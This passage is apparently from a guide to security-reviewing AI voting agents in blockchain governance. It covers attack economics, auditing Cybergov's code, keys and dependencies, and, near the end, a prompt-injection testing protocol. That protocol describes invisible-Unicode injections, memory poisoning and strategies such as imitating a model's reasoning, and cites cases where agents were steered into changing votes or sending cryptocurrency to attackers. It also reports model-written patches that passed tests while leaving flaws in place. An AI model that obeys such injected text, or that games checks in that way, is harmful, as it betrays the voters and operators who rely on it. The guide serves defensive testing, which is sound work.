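where $V$ is what the attacker gains if the proposal passes, $\Delta p$ is how much the attack raises the chance of passing, and $C$ is its cost. ENS used the same reasoning about its own treasury. It reckoned that buying control could return up to three times the outlay in some market conditions, as in December 2023. As a stopgap it delegated 3.8 million tokens to a contract that can only vote against proposals, which raises $C$ (ENS still judged the attack profitable afterwards).

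For an attack on an agent, $\Delta p$ has two parts:

$$\Delta p = q \times d.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the attack changes the agent's vote, and $d$ is the chance that the changed vote changes the result. A reviewer can estimate $q$ by testing. If the agent has weight $w$ out of a total of $T$ votes, turning its nay into an aye raises approval by $w/T$. This changes the result only if approval would otherwise have been below the threshold by at most $w/T$.

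Polkadot's referendum 1714 gives a figure for $T$. About 30.73 million DOT of voting weight opposed it, and an agent's 200,000 DOT is 0.65% of that. The referendum is useful only as a guide to turnout, because it was not a real contest. The proposer had made a mistake, retitled the referendum *Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard*, and posted a replacement. The aye vote was only 10 DOT, so hijacking Cybergov would not have changed the result. According to Polkadot, the September 2025 decision to cap the supply of DOT drew nearly 24 million DOT of voting power, which would make the agent's share about 0.83%.

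The formula can be applied to the request for 80,000 DOT described earlier, with an approval threshold of 50%, assuming that the attack always works ($q = 1$) and that the attacker would receive the whole sum. If the attacker treats every level of approval from 0 to 100% as equally likely, $d$ is 0.65% and the attack is worth about 520 DOT. The attack is worth more in a close race. In the table below, "close" means that approval would end up between 45% and 55% if the agent voted nay, with every value in that range equally likely. The low turnout figure comes from an older referendum, Subsquare's *Cancel Referendum 265*, which drew about 8.4 million DOT of voting weight.

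| Situation | Share of votes attacked | $\Delta p$ | Attack pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 30.73M votes, result wide open | 0.65% | 0.65% | 520 DOT |
| One agent, 30.73M votes, close race | 0.65% | 6.5% | 5,200 DOT |
| One agent, 8.4M votes, close race | 2.4% | 24% | 19,000 DOT |
| Five agents with one model, 30.73M votes, close race | 3.3% | 33% | 26,000 DOT |
| Five agents with one model, 8.4M votes, close race | 11.9% | 50% | 40,000 DOT |

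(The last row stops at 50% because half of those proposals would have passed anyway.)

If five agents share a model, wording that fools one may well fool the rest, giving an attacker five times the votes for little extra work. Reviewers can use the voting tests to measure how often models fail together. They could not check the Polkadot applications for overlap, because Cybergov's application did not name its models.

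Close votes also happen in practice. In May 2026, a request for about $2 million from the treasury of Cardano, another blockchain, won 65.21% of the vote but needed two thirds. It fell 1.46 percentage points short, according to the news site Parameter. One agent with 0.65% of the votes could not have made up the difference by switching from nay to aye, but three agents with 0.65% each could have.

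### Adjusting the figures

Conviction weighting, the multiplier for locked tokens, applies to approval but not to support, which makes it easy to miscalculate an agent's share of a vote. A referendum on a prediction-market experiment, Subsquare's *Treasury Proposal*, had 38 million weighted votes but only 9.45 million tokens of support. An agent's 200,000 weighted votes were equivalent to 0.53% of that vote. Dividing by the tokens of support instead gives 2.1%, about four times the correct share.

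Each agent's 200,000 DOT probably already includes the vote multiplier, since Subsquare lists the fourth cohort's delegations that way. If it doesn't, the sixfold multiplier would give each agent 1.2 million votes, or 3.9% of the turnout on referendum 1714.

Conviction voting, which gives tokens more votes the longer they are locked, also affects how much an attacker saves by hijacking the agent instead of buying votes. Buying 200,000 votes takes about 33,000 DOT locked for 224 days, or 2 million DOT with no lock. If the attack succeeds and the price of DOT falls, a buyer who locked tokens can't sell them until the lock ends. An attacker who hijacks the agent gets the same votes, but the locked tokens belong to the Web3 Foundation.

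An attacker may not need an aye vote. Near a 50% threshold, turning a nay into an abstention helps the proposal about half as much as turning it into an aye, and a cautious agent may be easier to confuse into abstaining than to persuade. All three of Cybergov's models abstained on referendum 1714, according to the analysis posted under the heading *Cybergov V0*. The whole referendum shows only about 20 DOT of support, so if the agent submitted that abstention, the tokens delegated to it did not count even as support. When a delegate abstains, the votes delegated to it apparently go uncounted. This matters if the delegates are there to stop bad proposals, which is how one delegate group described them in the discussion of Zendetta's *Reflections on the DV Program So Far & What's Next!?*, a review of Decentralized Voices.

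Influence on other voters is harder to quantify. That review estimated that 18.9% of outcomes would flip without the votes of the six delegates then in the programme. A commenter thought their influence was greater, because many people follow whoever votes first. If delegates with 2 million DOT copied Cybergov's early verdict, a successful attack on Cybergov would move 2.2 million votes, or 7.2% of the turnout on referendum 1714. Nobody seems to have measured how often this copying happens, so a reviewer should try several values for the number of votes copied.

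The formula also covers only attackers who want to make money. A rival who wants to make the agent look foolish may pay more than $V$. The attacker's gain is a poor measure of the community's loss, which can be larger. Finally, $C$ is the cost of one attempt only if the attacker starts afresh each time. An attacker can reuse successful wording in twenty proposals, which raises even the 520 DOT in the first row to more than 10,000.

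### How deep the review should go

*SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca et al., 2025) sorts blockchain agents by autonomy, from those that answer questions, to those that carry out instructions, to those that pursue goals over many steps. Autonomy is a reasonable guide to how an agent might go wrong, but the depth of the review should depend on what the agent's key allows it to do. An agent that only carries out instructions but has unrestricted access to a treasury is more dangerous than one that pursues goals over many steps but can only vote on small tips.

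An advising agent has no votes of its own, so $w$ is the voting weight of the people who rely on it. If only a handful of people read its summaries, a few days of checking should be enough. Once $w$ exceeds a typical delegate's share, the summaries should get the kind of hostile testing that a voting agent would get.

For an agent with delegated votes, the table helps show how much a review is worth. It would be odd to spend 50,000 DOT reviewing an agent whose capture is worth 520 DOT to an attacker, unless supporters expect its delegation to grow. Even a small agent needs a proper check of its key and server, though, because a stolen key sets $q$ to 1 for every open referendum at once, while a manipulative proposal usually affects one vote and may fail.

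An agent that submits proposals needs more, because whoever controls it chooses $V$. The reviewer should set $V$ to the largest sum available on any track open to the agent, not the size of its usual requests.

When an agent can execute payments on its own judgement, no other voters can block them, so $d$ is 1. Suppose the agent can move 1 million DOT and a given trick fools it once in a hundred attempts. Each attempt is then worth 10,000 DOT on average, and the attacker can keep trying. Testing is unlikely to lower $q$ enough to solve this, so most of the review should consist of trying to bypass the limits outside the model.

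## Auditing the agent's code, infrastructure and keys

An attacker who steals a voting agent's signing key, or edits the file that holds the models' verdict, can cast any vote without having to influence the models. Reviewers use the code audit and the vulnerability assessment to find weaknesses that would allow this.

Cybergov is a good practice case because Karim published its code and described its design in detail in *Cybergov V0*. The checks below are an exercise based only on the published design. They are not findings, and the code may already handle many of the problems they cover.

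### Freezing a version and listing its parts

An audit needs one exact version of the code, usually a commit, which is a saved state with its own identifier. For an AI agent, that version must also include the models' names and versions, their instructions and settings, and the server configuration. Karim wrote that he could plug new language models into Cybergov without changing the code much. If an auditor fixed only the code version, the programme could receive a different agent from the one the auditor approved.

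Hosted models are harder to audit because a provider may update one without changing its name. Karim's application named OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The operator should request a dated version where the provider offers one, or run an open model from a file whose hash the reviewers have recorded.

The reviewers then list every component. Romandini and colleagues divide blockchain agents into four layers: the application that users see, the agent itself, the software that talks to the blockchain, and the blockchain. It is easy to forget the software in between. Cybergov's list would include:

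- two virtual servers, one running a scheduling program called Prefect and the other doing most of the work;
- public runners, which are temporary machines that the code-hosting site GitHub provides, and which run the code that calls the voting models;
- four language models, one to condense the proposal and three to vote;
- online file storage, with a delivery network that serves the files to the public;
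- Substrate Sidecar, a program through which the agent reads the blockchain and submits transactions;
- Subsquare, which supplies the proposals and displays the agent's comments;
- code libraries such as DSPy, which structures requests to language models;
- the proxy accounts, and the main account on its offline device.

The reviewers record each component's version, who controls it and which secrets it holds. Karim controlled his servers and storage, but not GitHub, Subsquare or the model providers.

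### From proposal to signed vote

Once they have the list, the reviewers follow one proposal through the system. Wherever one component passes data to another, they ask who could change the data at that point and whether the next component would detect the change.

In Cybergov, a scheduled job checks for new proposals every hour. A reviewer would deliberately break the connection to see whether the job later picks up a proposal it missed. They would also run the same task twice. Karim designed the steps to be safe to repeat, but language models can answer differently the second time, so a retry after a crash might replace an aye with a nay. Failure at this stage would usually result in a missed vote.

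The worker server then downloads the proposal from Subsquare and saves it. A proposal's description can misstate what the network will carry out, as at Tornado Cash, so a reviewer would check that the agent takes the amount and recipient from the blockchain and compares them with the description. Cybergov also limits the length of proposals, so a reviewer would check how it handles text beyond the limit. If the program cuts off the end, a team could put a modest summary at the top and the real budget after the cut. Abstaining on overlong proposals would be safer. If the agent mishandles either step, it could cast a wrong vote and still give a sensible explanation for it.

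Next comes the condensing model, whose mistakes reach all three voting models. The reviewer would run a few dozen old proposals through this step and compare the extracted amounts with the real ones. They would also check that the voting models still see the original text. (Text that an attacker has written to mislead the model is a matter for the attack tests.)

To start the vote, the worker launches a GitHub runner and passes it only the network's name and the proposal's number, which leaves an attacker little to tamper with. The runner fetches the code and the cleaned data, calls the three models and works out the verdict. The reviewer would check who can launch this job and who can change the code it fetches. Karim invited the public to submit changes to the models' instructions, so the reviewer would confirm that no submitted change can run with access to the agent's secrets until Karim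 has approved it. They would also test malformed answers, such as a reply containing both "aye" and "nay", and missing replies, because a program that took the first word it recognised would sometimes turn an unclear answer into a vote.

The result then goes back to the worker for signing, and a reviewer should spend the most time on this step. The runner computes hashes of the models' outputs, but *Cybergov V0* doesn't say whether the voting task checks the result it fetches against those hashes before signing. If it doesn't, and the result passes through the file storage, anyone who can write to that storage could change a nay to an aye before the worker signs it. Karim wrote that nobody could tamper with the data and still have it check out. That should be true for anyone who verifies the vote later, but the vote would already have counted, and if it was cast in the last hours of a referendum,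 the discovery might come too late to help.

To submit the vote, the program loads a proxy account's key and sends the vote and a hash in one batch. Polkadot's ordinary batch call reports success even when one of the calls in it fails. The reviewer would therefore check that the program confirms that the vote succeeded, not just the batch. Otherwise the agent might publish its reasons for a vote it never cast.

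The strongest part of the design is the split between the offline main account and the proxy accounts, which have governance rights only. The reviewer would check on the blockchain which actions those rights cover, because a general governance permission may let the holder submit proposals as well as vote. That would give the agent a higher grade of authority than the operator intended. A thief with a proxy key could vote in the agent's name on every open referendum until Karim got to the offline device and cancelled the proxy. A thief with the main key could also appoint new proxies, but neither thief could take the Web3 Foundation's tokens.

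Finally, the agent posts its reasons in a comment on Subsquare. The reviewer would check that a link in a proposal can't end up in this comment, where it would look like the agent's own recommendation. At launch, each comment linked to the agent's latest vote on the proposal, so after a re-vote, an old comment would have led readers to the reasons for a different vote. Karim planned a script to fix this.

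### Reading the code and scanning it

Nobody can read every line with equal attention, so people should read the most important code by hand. This is the code that handles the keys, turns the models' answers into a vote, or selects what enters the brief. It needs manual review because the likely mistakes are in its logic. For instance, a program might count a failed model call as an abstention, then treat two failed calls as agreement between two models.

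Static analysis examines code without running it and finds known patterns of error, such as a password left in a file or a system command that includes text from an untrusted source. It is worth running because AI agents have many ordinary software flaws. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), the testing tool AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities across 20 popular open-source agent applications.

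A dependency scan compares the agent's libraries with public databases of known flaws, so it can't detect a library that someone poisoned an hour ago. This kind of attack hit LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a single way to call many different language models, in March 2026. The attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the malware ran on installation and sent credentials and files to a remote server. According to Willison (2026), it searched the folders where Bitcoin, Ethereum and other cryptocurrency wallets keep their data. He also traced the likely source of the stolen credentials to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process.

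*LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that many people have LiteLLM without having chosen it, because frameworks such as DSPy install it. Karim built Cybergov with DSPy, so a reviewer of a similar agent would look for LiteLLM even if the operator never mentioned it. There is no sign that the attack affected Cybergov, whose cohort had ended two months earlier. Auditors have to inspect the packages that the agent installs, because the fake versions on PyPI had no counterpart in LiteLLM's public code and an auditor who read only that code would have found nothing wrong.

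The best protection was pinning every dependency to an exact, safe version. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that LiteLLM's official server image escaped the compromise because its makers had done this. Operators can do the same and also record a hash of each package. They should keep the voting key off any machine that downloads new software. A reviewer checking whether a past build was exposed should assume the longest plausible exposure period. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* puts the end of the exposure at about 11:25 UTC that day, but Integrity360 counts anyone who installed the package before about 16:00 as exposed.

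### Smart contracts, if there are any

Cybergov has no smart contract of its own, because proxy accounts and delegation are built into Polkadot. Other agents vote through contracts that the DAO already uses. DeGov, for instance, builds on OpenZeppelin's Governor, a widely used set of voting contracts. When an agent uses existing contracts, the reviewer mainly needs to check that it calls the right one with the right arguments.

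An agent needs a full contract audit when its operator has written new contracts for it, for example to pool delegations or pay out money. The auditors should check who can upgrade the contracts, whether anyone can withdraw more voting power than they put in, and whether the stated spending limit covers every way money can leave.

### The system as it runs

A program can pass the audit and still run on a server with a guessable password. The vulnerability assessment therefore tests the installed system, with the operator's written permission and within agreed limits. Permission from Karim would cover his own servers, but not an attack on GitHub or Subsquare. Cybergov also runs on Paseo, the test network, so reviewers could attack the whole chain there without risking a real vote, provided the test accounts share no keys with the real ones.

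The reviewer would start with the server that runs Prefect. Prefect starts the other tasks and stores their secrets, so whoever controls it effectively controls the agent. The reviewer would check whether the control page is reachable from the internet, whether it requires a login, and who else has an account. They would then try to get from the worker server to the scheduler, and vice versa.

Karim used public runners so that anyone could inspect the models' work, but this also means anyone can read a key that the program prints to the log by mistake. A reviewer would search the old logs for keys and check that the runner has only the access it needs to call the models and store their answers. It should have no access to the voting key.

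Karim put a delivery network in front of the stored files instead of opening the storage itself to the public. The reviewer would confirm that visitors can't write to the storage and that it keeps the earlier version of any overwritten file. They would also test the interfaces to other services by sending false or incomplete replies. A hijacked copy of Substrate Sidecar couldn't sign a vote, because the agent signs votes before submitting them, but it could hide a proposal from the agent or silently drop a vote.

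For every secret, the reviewers write down where it is, which people and programs can read it, and how long it takes to replace. Moving the voting key into a hardware module stops a thief from copying it, but an intruder on the server could still use the module to sign votes. A separate signing program can add protection if it accepts only votes on permitted tracks and checks each one against the hash from the runner.

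Reviewers should time how long recovery takes. Karim estimated that a qualified engineer could get the system running in about three hours, which would be easy to test by giving an engineer the instructions. The time it takes to cut off a stolen key matters more. Karim ran the project alone and designed it to need almost no daily maintenance, so a reviewer would ask who would notice a strange vote while he was on holiday, and whether that person could do anything about it.

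### Ranking the findings

A review of this size may produce dozens of findings, and the operator needs to know which to fix first. Most reviewers rank flaws by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could exploit them. The standard method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10.

CVSS can rank a voting agent's flaws in the wrong order, with an outage above a changed vote. Under version 3.1, a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet without logging in scores 7.5 if it shuts the agent down completely, but 5.3 if it lets the attacker alter a limited amount of data. A scorer who doesn't know the system may well put a single changed vote in the second category. Ranking the outage higher makes sense for a web shop, where an outage stops all sales.

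For a voting agent, it is more useful to estimate the harm from a flaw as

$$H = n \times \Delta p \times V,$$

where $n$ is the number of votes affected before someone notices and stops it, and $\Delta p$ and $V$ are again the change in a proposal's chance of passing and the sum at stake. At 520 DOT for each false aye, as in the wide-open race for 80,000 DOT, a flaw that goes unnoticed for twenty proposals has an $H$ of 10,400 DOT. Now suppose that another flaw stops the agent for a week, and it misses three similar proposals that it would have opposed. A missing nay helps a proposal about half as much as a false aye, so $H$ is roughly 3 × 260, or 780 DOT. The hidden flaw is about thirteen times worse, mainly because an outage is easy to see.

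The order can change if an attacker can choose when the outage happens. An agent that fails in the last hour of a hostile proposal may be the one vote that was missing, and a flaw that allows this deserves a higher rank. A workable scale for an agent with delegated votes might look like this, with hypothetical examples:

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An outsider can cast votes, or change them without leaving a trace | The scheduler's control page is open to the internet |
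| High | Someone with partial access can change a vote, or an outsider can stop the agent at a chosen moment | The voting task signs a result without checking its hash |
| Medium | The agent stops or misses votes, and people can see that it has | A failed download makes the agent skip a proposal |
| Low | Votes are unaffected | An old comment links to the reasons for a newer vote |

The programme should agree on its severity scale before the audit starts, when nobody yet knows whose flaws will get which rating. It should not copy severity ratings from an AI tool. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that Anthropic's Claude models had found in open-source software. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the software's maintainers put 51.3% in those categories.

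### Fixing and testing again

After the operator fixes a flaw, the reviewers repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and read the changed code. A fix can stop the original attack and still leave the flaw exploitable. Suppose the operator makes the voting task compare the result with its hash, but keeps the hash in the same storage as the result. The task will detect a change to the result alone, but an attacker who can write to that storage can replace the hash as well. The task should take the hash from somewhere the attacker can't write, such as the runner's log.

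Checking repairs matters more now that operators can ask a language model to write them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious, complex vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Most flaws in a small voting agent would be simpler than these, but a model's patch is still not a sufficient reason to close a finding.

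Once the fixes are shown to work, the repaired version becomes the new frozen version. The final report gives its identifier and lists every finding the operator decided not to fix, with the reason.

### What AI auditing tools find and miss

AI tools can now do much of this work. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

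The best-studied benchmark for blockchain code is EVMBench, which contains 120 known flaws from 40 past audits of smart contracts. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested 26 combinations of models and tools in late February and early March, and the best found 47.5% of the flaws. They concluded that such agents could not replace human auditors. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, got higher scores with models available in late May. GPT-5.5 detected 79 of the 120 flaws (66%), and 97 (81%) when it had access to a collection of *skills*, which are packages of written instructions for a particular job.

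Some of that success may come from memory. Peng and colleagues note that about 36 of the 40 audits predate August 2025, so the models could have seen the published reports in training. To test for this, they also collected 22 real attacks that happened after all the tested models were released. The best model found 65% of the underlying flaws, which suggests that models can find flaws they did not see in training. But in 110 attempts, no model turned a flaw into a complete, profitable attack, so a tool's failure to exploit a flaw is poor evidence that the flaw is harmless.

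The scores understate the practical problem of false alarms. GPT-5.5 with skills reported 293 findings to get its 97 matches, and the other models that Gao and colleagues tested did worse. Someone has to check each finding that doesn't match a known flaw, because it may be a real flaw that the original auditors missed.

Reviewers also need to confirm that a tool followed its instructions. GPT-5.5 opened at least one skill in all 40 audits, while Claude Opus 4.8 had the same collection available and never opened any of it. Claude's score still rose from 62 to 64, so a difference of two or three flaws between tools probably means very little. The skills are strongest on classic mistakes. Of the 83 that Gao and colleagues collected, 41 covered reentrancy, where an attacker calls a contract again before it has finished the first call. Far fewer covered governance manipulation, which matters most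 here.

Models also differ in which issues they flag. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports research by Echo, a security vendor, in which three models examined the same code and raised 121 potential issues between them but agreed on only one. This is a good reason to run several tools, though it is hard to say how much each one missed without knowing how many of the 121 issues were real.

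Testing a live system without seeing its code remains harder. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests AI agents on 100 practice websites and interfaces, and counts one as solved only when the agent proves every step of the attack. On 25 November, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solved. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest flagships were not among the top five, so the best result may already be higher. Reviewers of a voting agent can make the job easier by giving the tool the source code, the component list and the threat model. Peng and colleagues report that, in EVMBench's own experiments, human-provided context raised one agent's success at exploiting flaws from 65.2% to 95.7%.

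AI can also build tools for the review before anyone starts looking for flaws. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits spent six months having AI agents build analysis tools for an unfamiliar blockchain system. The tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. Six months is too long for a hobby project with 200,000 delegated votes, but reviewers could build something smaller, such as a test program that replays old referenda through the agent while altering one file at a time.

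The largest body of field data comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings in open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of that ledger by the security company VulnCheck, using figures from 2 November. The ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Candidate findings totalled 37,966.

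The figure of 217 makes the result that VulnCheck presents as a failure look worse than it was. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts 629 findings for which maintainers have released a fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 217 are the ones among those 629 marked "fixed" in the ledger, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws reported, though some of the reports were recent.

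Anthropic's accuracy figures need similar care. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94.2% as real, but these included duplicates and flaws that maintainers may never fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, with a warning that some might be false alarms. One recipient was curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had published 34 of the reports, of which it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine.

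Possible flaws are now easy to find, but people still have to check them. A governance programme that asks for an "AI audit" may receive 300 findings and have nobody who can tell which ten matter. It should ask applicants for confirmed findings, each with steps that someone else can follow to reproduce the problem, and budget most of the money for checking.

### Automated scans of add-ons

Agents can also acquire new abilities after the audit, when an operator installs a skill from a public marketplace. Some marketplaces, such as ClawHub, scan skills automatically. One ClawHub skill lets an agent query DeGov's governance data and pay small fees for it from the agent's own wallet. ClawHub's *DAO Governance* (2026) shows that a scan on 19 March used the model GPT-5-mini to compare the skill's files with its stated purpose, and rated the skill "benign" with high confidence.

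The notes under the verdict are more useful than the verdict. They warn that the skill stores its wallet and may store the wallet's passphrase in a file next to it, so anyone who copies the folder could get both. They advise putting only a small test amount in the wallet and running the skill in isolation first. They add that the skill looks for an older wallet in another folder and may import it. If the machine holds a voting key, a reviewer would want to know which folder that is.

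The scan is narrower than an audit. It checks whether the package does what its description promises, and a skill can do exactly that and still be unsafe to run alongside a voting key. The scan also treated downloads of standard packages as normal. That is usually right, but five days later the poisoned versions of LiteLLM appeared under a standard package name. People who write malicious add-ons can evade such scanners, so a clean result should never be the only check. An operator who wants to add a skill after admission should treat it as a change to the frozen version and have someone read the code.

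## Testing for prompt injection

An audit can show that a proposal's text reached the model unaltered, but the text itself may contain an attack. A language model receives its instructions and the proposal as one sequence of words, and the agent's code doesn't determine which parts the model will follow, so reviewers have to give the agent hostile text and see how it votes.

The operator can't simply keep out text that may contain prompt injections. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* that access controls can protect critical infrastructure, but a democratic system has to accept text from its participants. An agent has to read a proposal to judge it, and the proposal's author is often the person who would receive the money.

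### Where hostile text gets in

The most obvious place to inject a prompt is the proposal itself, which can contain characters that people can't see. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes a political scientist's personal voting delegate, built on Claude Opus 4.5. The delegate recommended voting against a shareholder proposal that asked Microsoft to report on the human rights risks of its AI systems. It switched sides after the author added a message in invisible Unicode characters claiming that large investors and voting advisers supported the proposal. According to the author, advanced models often notice such text and object to it, but not always. This particular attack is easy to prevent, because a program can delete invisible characters before the model reads anything.

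People other than the proposer can write comments, even after other delegates have looked at the proposal. A rival could use a comment to turn the agent against a good project. Cybergov avoided this risk by reading only the proposal. The author can also change a linked document between the time a person reads it and the time the agent does, or set up the website to send the person and the agent different text.

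Attacks through stored memory are slower and harder to notice. An attacker plants a false record in one conversation or proposal, and it later influences the vote on a proposal that contains nothing suspicious. Internoun described a design in which GoverNoun's conversations go into its memory in real time. Cybergov started without a searchable store of past proposals, but in *Cybergov V0* Karim suggested that a later version might have one. An attacker could then submit a proposal that was certain to fail, just so that its text would be stored and influence a later vote.

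GoverNoun already took input from lobbying, chat servers and forums, and Internoun planned to add more sources for Polkadot, including "social sentiment and expert opinions". Reviewers should test each source separately, because each is open to different attackers. Injected text that fails in a proposal may work in a chat message that the agent takes for community opinion.

### Kinds of attack

Gudiño and colleagues sort attacks along four dimensions. An attack may use ordinary language or strings that look more like code. It may tell the model to ignore its task, or supply a fake answer and then set a new task. It may support or criticise the policy under discussion. It may rely on emotional appeals, false authority, misleading statistics, direct orders, or the claim that agreement is impossible.

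*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger catalogue, drawn from a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. It sorts the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, at 4.3%, was to imitate the model's own reasoning, so that the model seems to have reached the attacker's conclusion already. Telling the model to skip its safety checks succeeded almost as often (4.1%), as did promising rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%). How widely one attack can work matters more than these small differences. A group of 63 nearly identical texts, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

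Most of the competition's scenarios also required the attacker to hide the attack from the user in the agent's reply. A voting agent publishes its reasons, so an attacker would want both an aye vote and a sensible explanation for it. Testers should save the explanation with every vote and show a sample of them to someone who doesn't know which runs contained an attack. If that person can't tell which explanations came from attacked runs, other delegates probably won't notice a real attack.

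### Persuasion or injection?

Proposals are supposed to persuade, so an agent that changes its vote from nay to aye after a team adds an independent audit of its past work is doing its job. A test that counted this change as a successful attack would favour agents that ignore evidence. As a rough rule, evidence is about the proposal itself, and text about how the agent should judge the proposal is an injection.

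The rule is hard to apply to some real cases. The political scientist built a second agent, on Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed it to follow the principles of ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. With the right instructions, the agent agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real proposals, and rewording a proposal swayed it much less than it swayed a model without those instructions. At first, the agent opposed a proposal that Disney prepare a quantitative report on its diversity efforts. The political scientist then added a section to the proposal that offered an "evaluation framework", called the subject a priority for institutional investors, and said that major asset managers had publicly supported these ideas. The agent then supported the proposal.

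A Polkadot version could be even harder. A team might add a section called "How to assess this request", in which it asks delegates to focus on cost per month of developer time and says that the community adopted this standard in an earlier vote. A careful human delegate might welcome the section if that vote took place, but otherwise the team is lying. In either case, the model may follow the section as new instructions in place of the operator's.

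Testers can partly separate these effects by running two more versions of the proposal. One keeps the factual claims and removes the advice on how to judge them, and the other keeps the advice and removes the claims. If only the advice changes the vote, that counts as injection. If the claims alone change it, the agent was persuaded, and the testers should ask whether the claims were true and whether the agent could have checked them. An agent that believes a false claim about a community vote has a serious weakness, but a filter for hidden instructions won't fix it. Sometimes the vote changes only when both parts are present. People will disagree about how to classify those cases, so the testers should report them separately and publish the wording with the result.

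The political scientist recommends instructing agents to discount claims about who supports a proposal and focus on what the proposal would require. This might have prevented both failures, because the hidden message about Microsoft also used invented endorsements.

### A test protocol

Gudiño and colleagues used matched pairs, a method that suits a voting agent well. Each of their original prompts contained a British policy question and three to six written opinions. They made up to 80 copies of each prompt and replaced one opinion in each copy with an attack. A language model wrote a consensus statement for the original and for each copy, and a second program classified each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous.

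In this design, the attack replaced a real opinion, so some changes in the verdict may have come from the missing opinion, especially where opinions were evenly split. To avoid this flaw in a voting test, reviewers should add the attack to the proposal without changing anything else. They should also test a third version with a harmless addition of about the same length, to measure how often any extra text changes the vote.

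The reviewers might begin with 60 past proposals on which the unaltered agent votes nay and an aye would have lost the treasury money. The attacker tries to change each vote to aye. Some of the proposals should be contested, because Gudiño and colleagues found that attacks worked best when opinions were finely balanced. One delegate's vote may also matter most on these proposals. A smaller set of good proposals, on which the attacker tries to get a nay, covers the case of a rival who wants to block someone else's project.

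Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that injecting openly malicious instructions in tests can overstate a model's resistance, since the model may refuse to do harm even after it has fallen for the injection. Their tests at Google DeepMind therefore used harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. An agent has even less reason to refuse an aye vote on safety grounds, because aye is one of its normal outputs.

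The testers run every version about ten times, through the complete system and with the memory reset each time. For Cybergov, this would include the condensing model. The *vote-flip rate* is then

$$F = \frac{\text{runs in which the vote differs from the usual vote on the unaltered proposal}}{\text{all runs}}.$$

The report should give this figure for all three versions. If 9% of votes flip under attack and 6% flip when the testers add harmless text, the attack accounts for only about three percentage points. The report should also separate flips to aye from flips to abstention, and list the proposals that flipped most often. An average of 5% could mean every proposal flips occasionally or three of the 60 flip every time, and an attacker would much prefer the second case.

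The first round of testing can use a fixed list of known attacks, which takes little effort. In the second round, the attackers should know the agent's instructions and defences, see the result of each attempt and adjust the next one. Real attackers on Cybergov would have most of this information, because Karim published the code along with the inputs and outputs of every vote.

Kurakin and colleagues automated this kind of attack. For each of 100 scenarios, eight teams of two AI agents looked for text that would make the target model call the wrong tool. The agents could see one another's best attempts and leave notes on a shared board. Each agent had 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320. The attacks worked much better when the attacker carried lessons from one scenario to the next. When the strongest attacker used a fixed collection of strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the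 first 150 attempts in 34% of scenarios. When the same attacker started with no strategies but added new ones after each success, that figure fell to 5%. Reviewers should therefore let their attackers learn across the whole set of proposals.

When an attack works, the testers should repeat it about 20 times, since the first success may have been luck. In the competition, successful attacks on the more robust models worked again at least half the time. The operator needs details of the successful attacks to repair the agent, but the testers should hold a few back for the retest. Otherwise the operator may block only the wordings in the report.

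### What the experiments found

Gudiño and colleagues tested three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B, and found them all widely vulnerable. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible seemed to work better than emotional appeals or false statistics, although the results varied so much that the ranking is uncertain.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on agents that handle cryptocurrency. The researchers connected an agent built with ElizaOS, a popular framework, to a wallet and a social media account. When they asked it for money in a reply to one of its posts, it sent them real ether. This attack stopped working when they put outside text between markers and told the model to treat everything between them as data. They then used a message on the chat service Discord to plant a false conversation in the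 agent's memory. When someone later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address.

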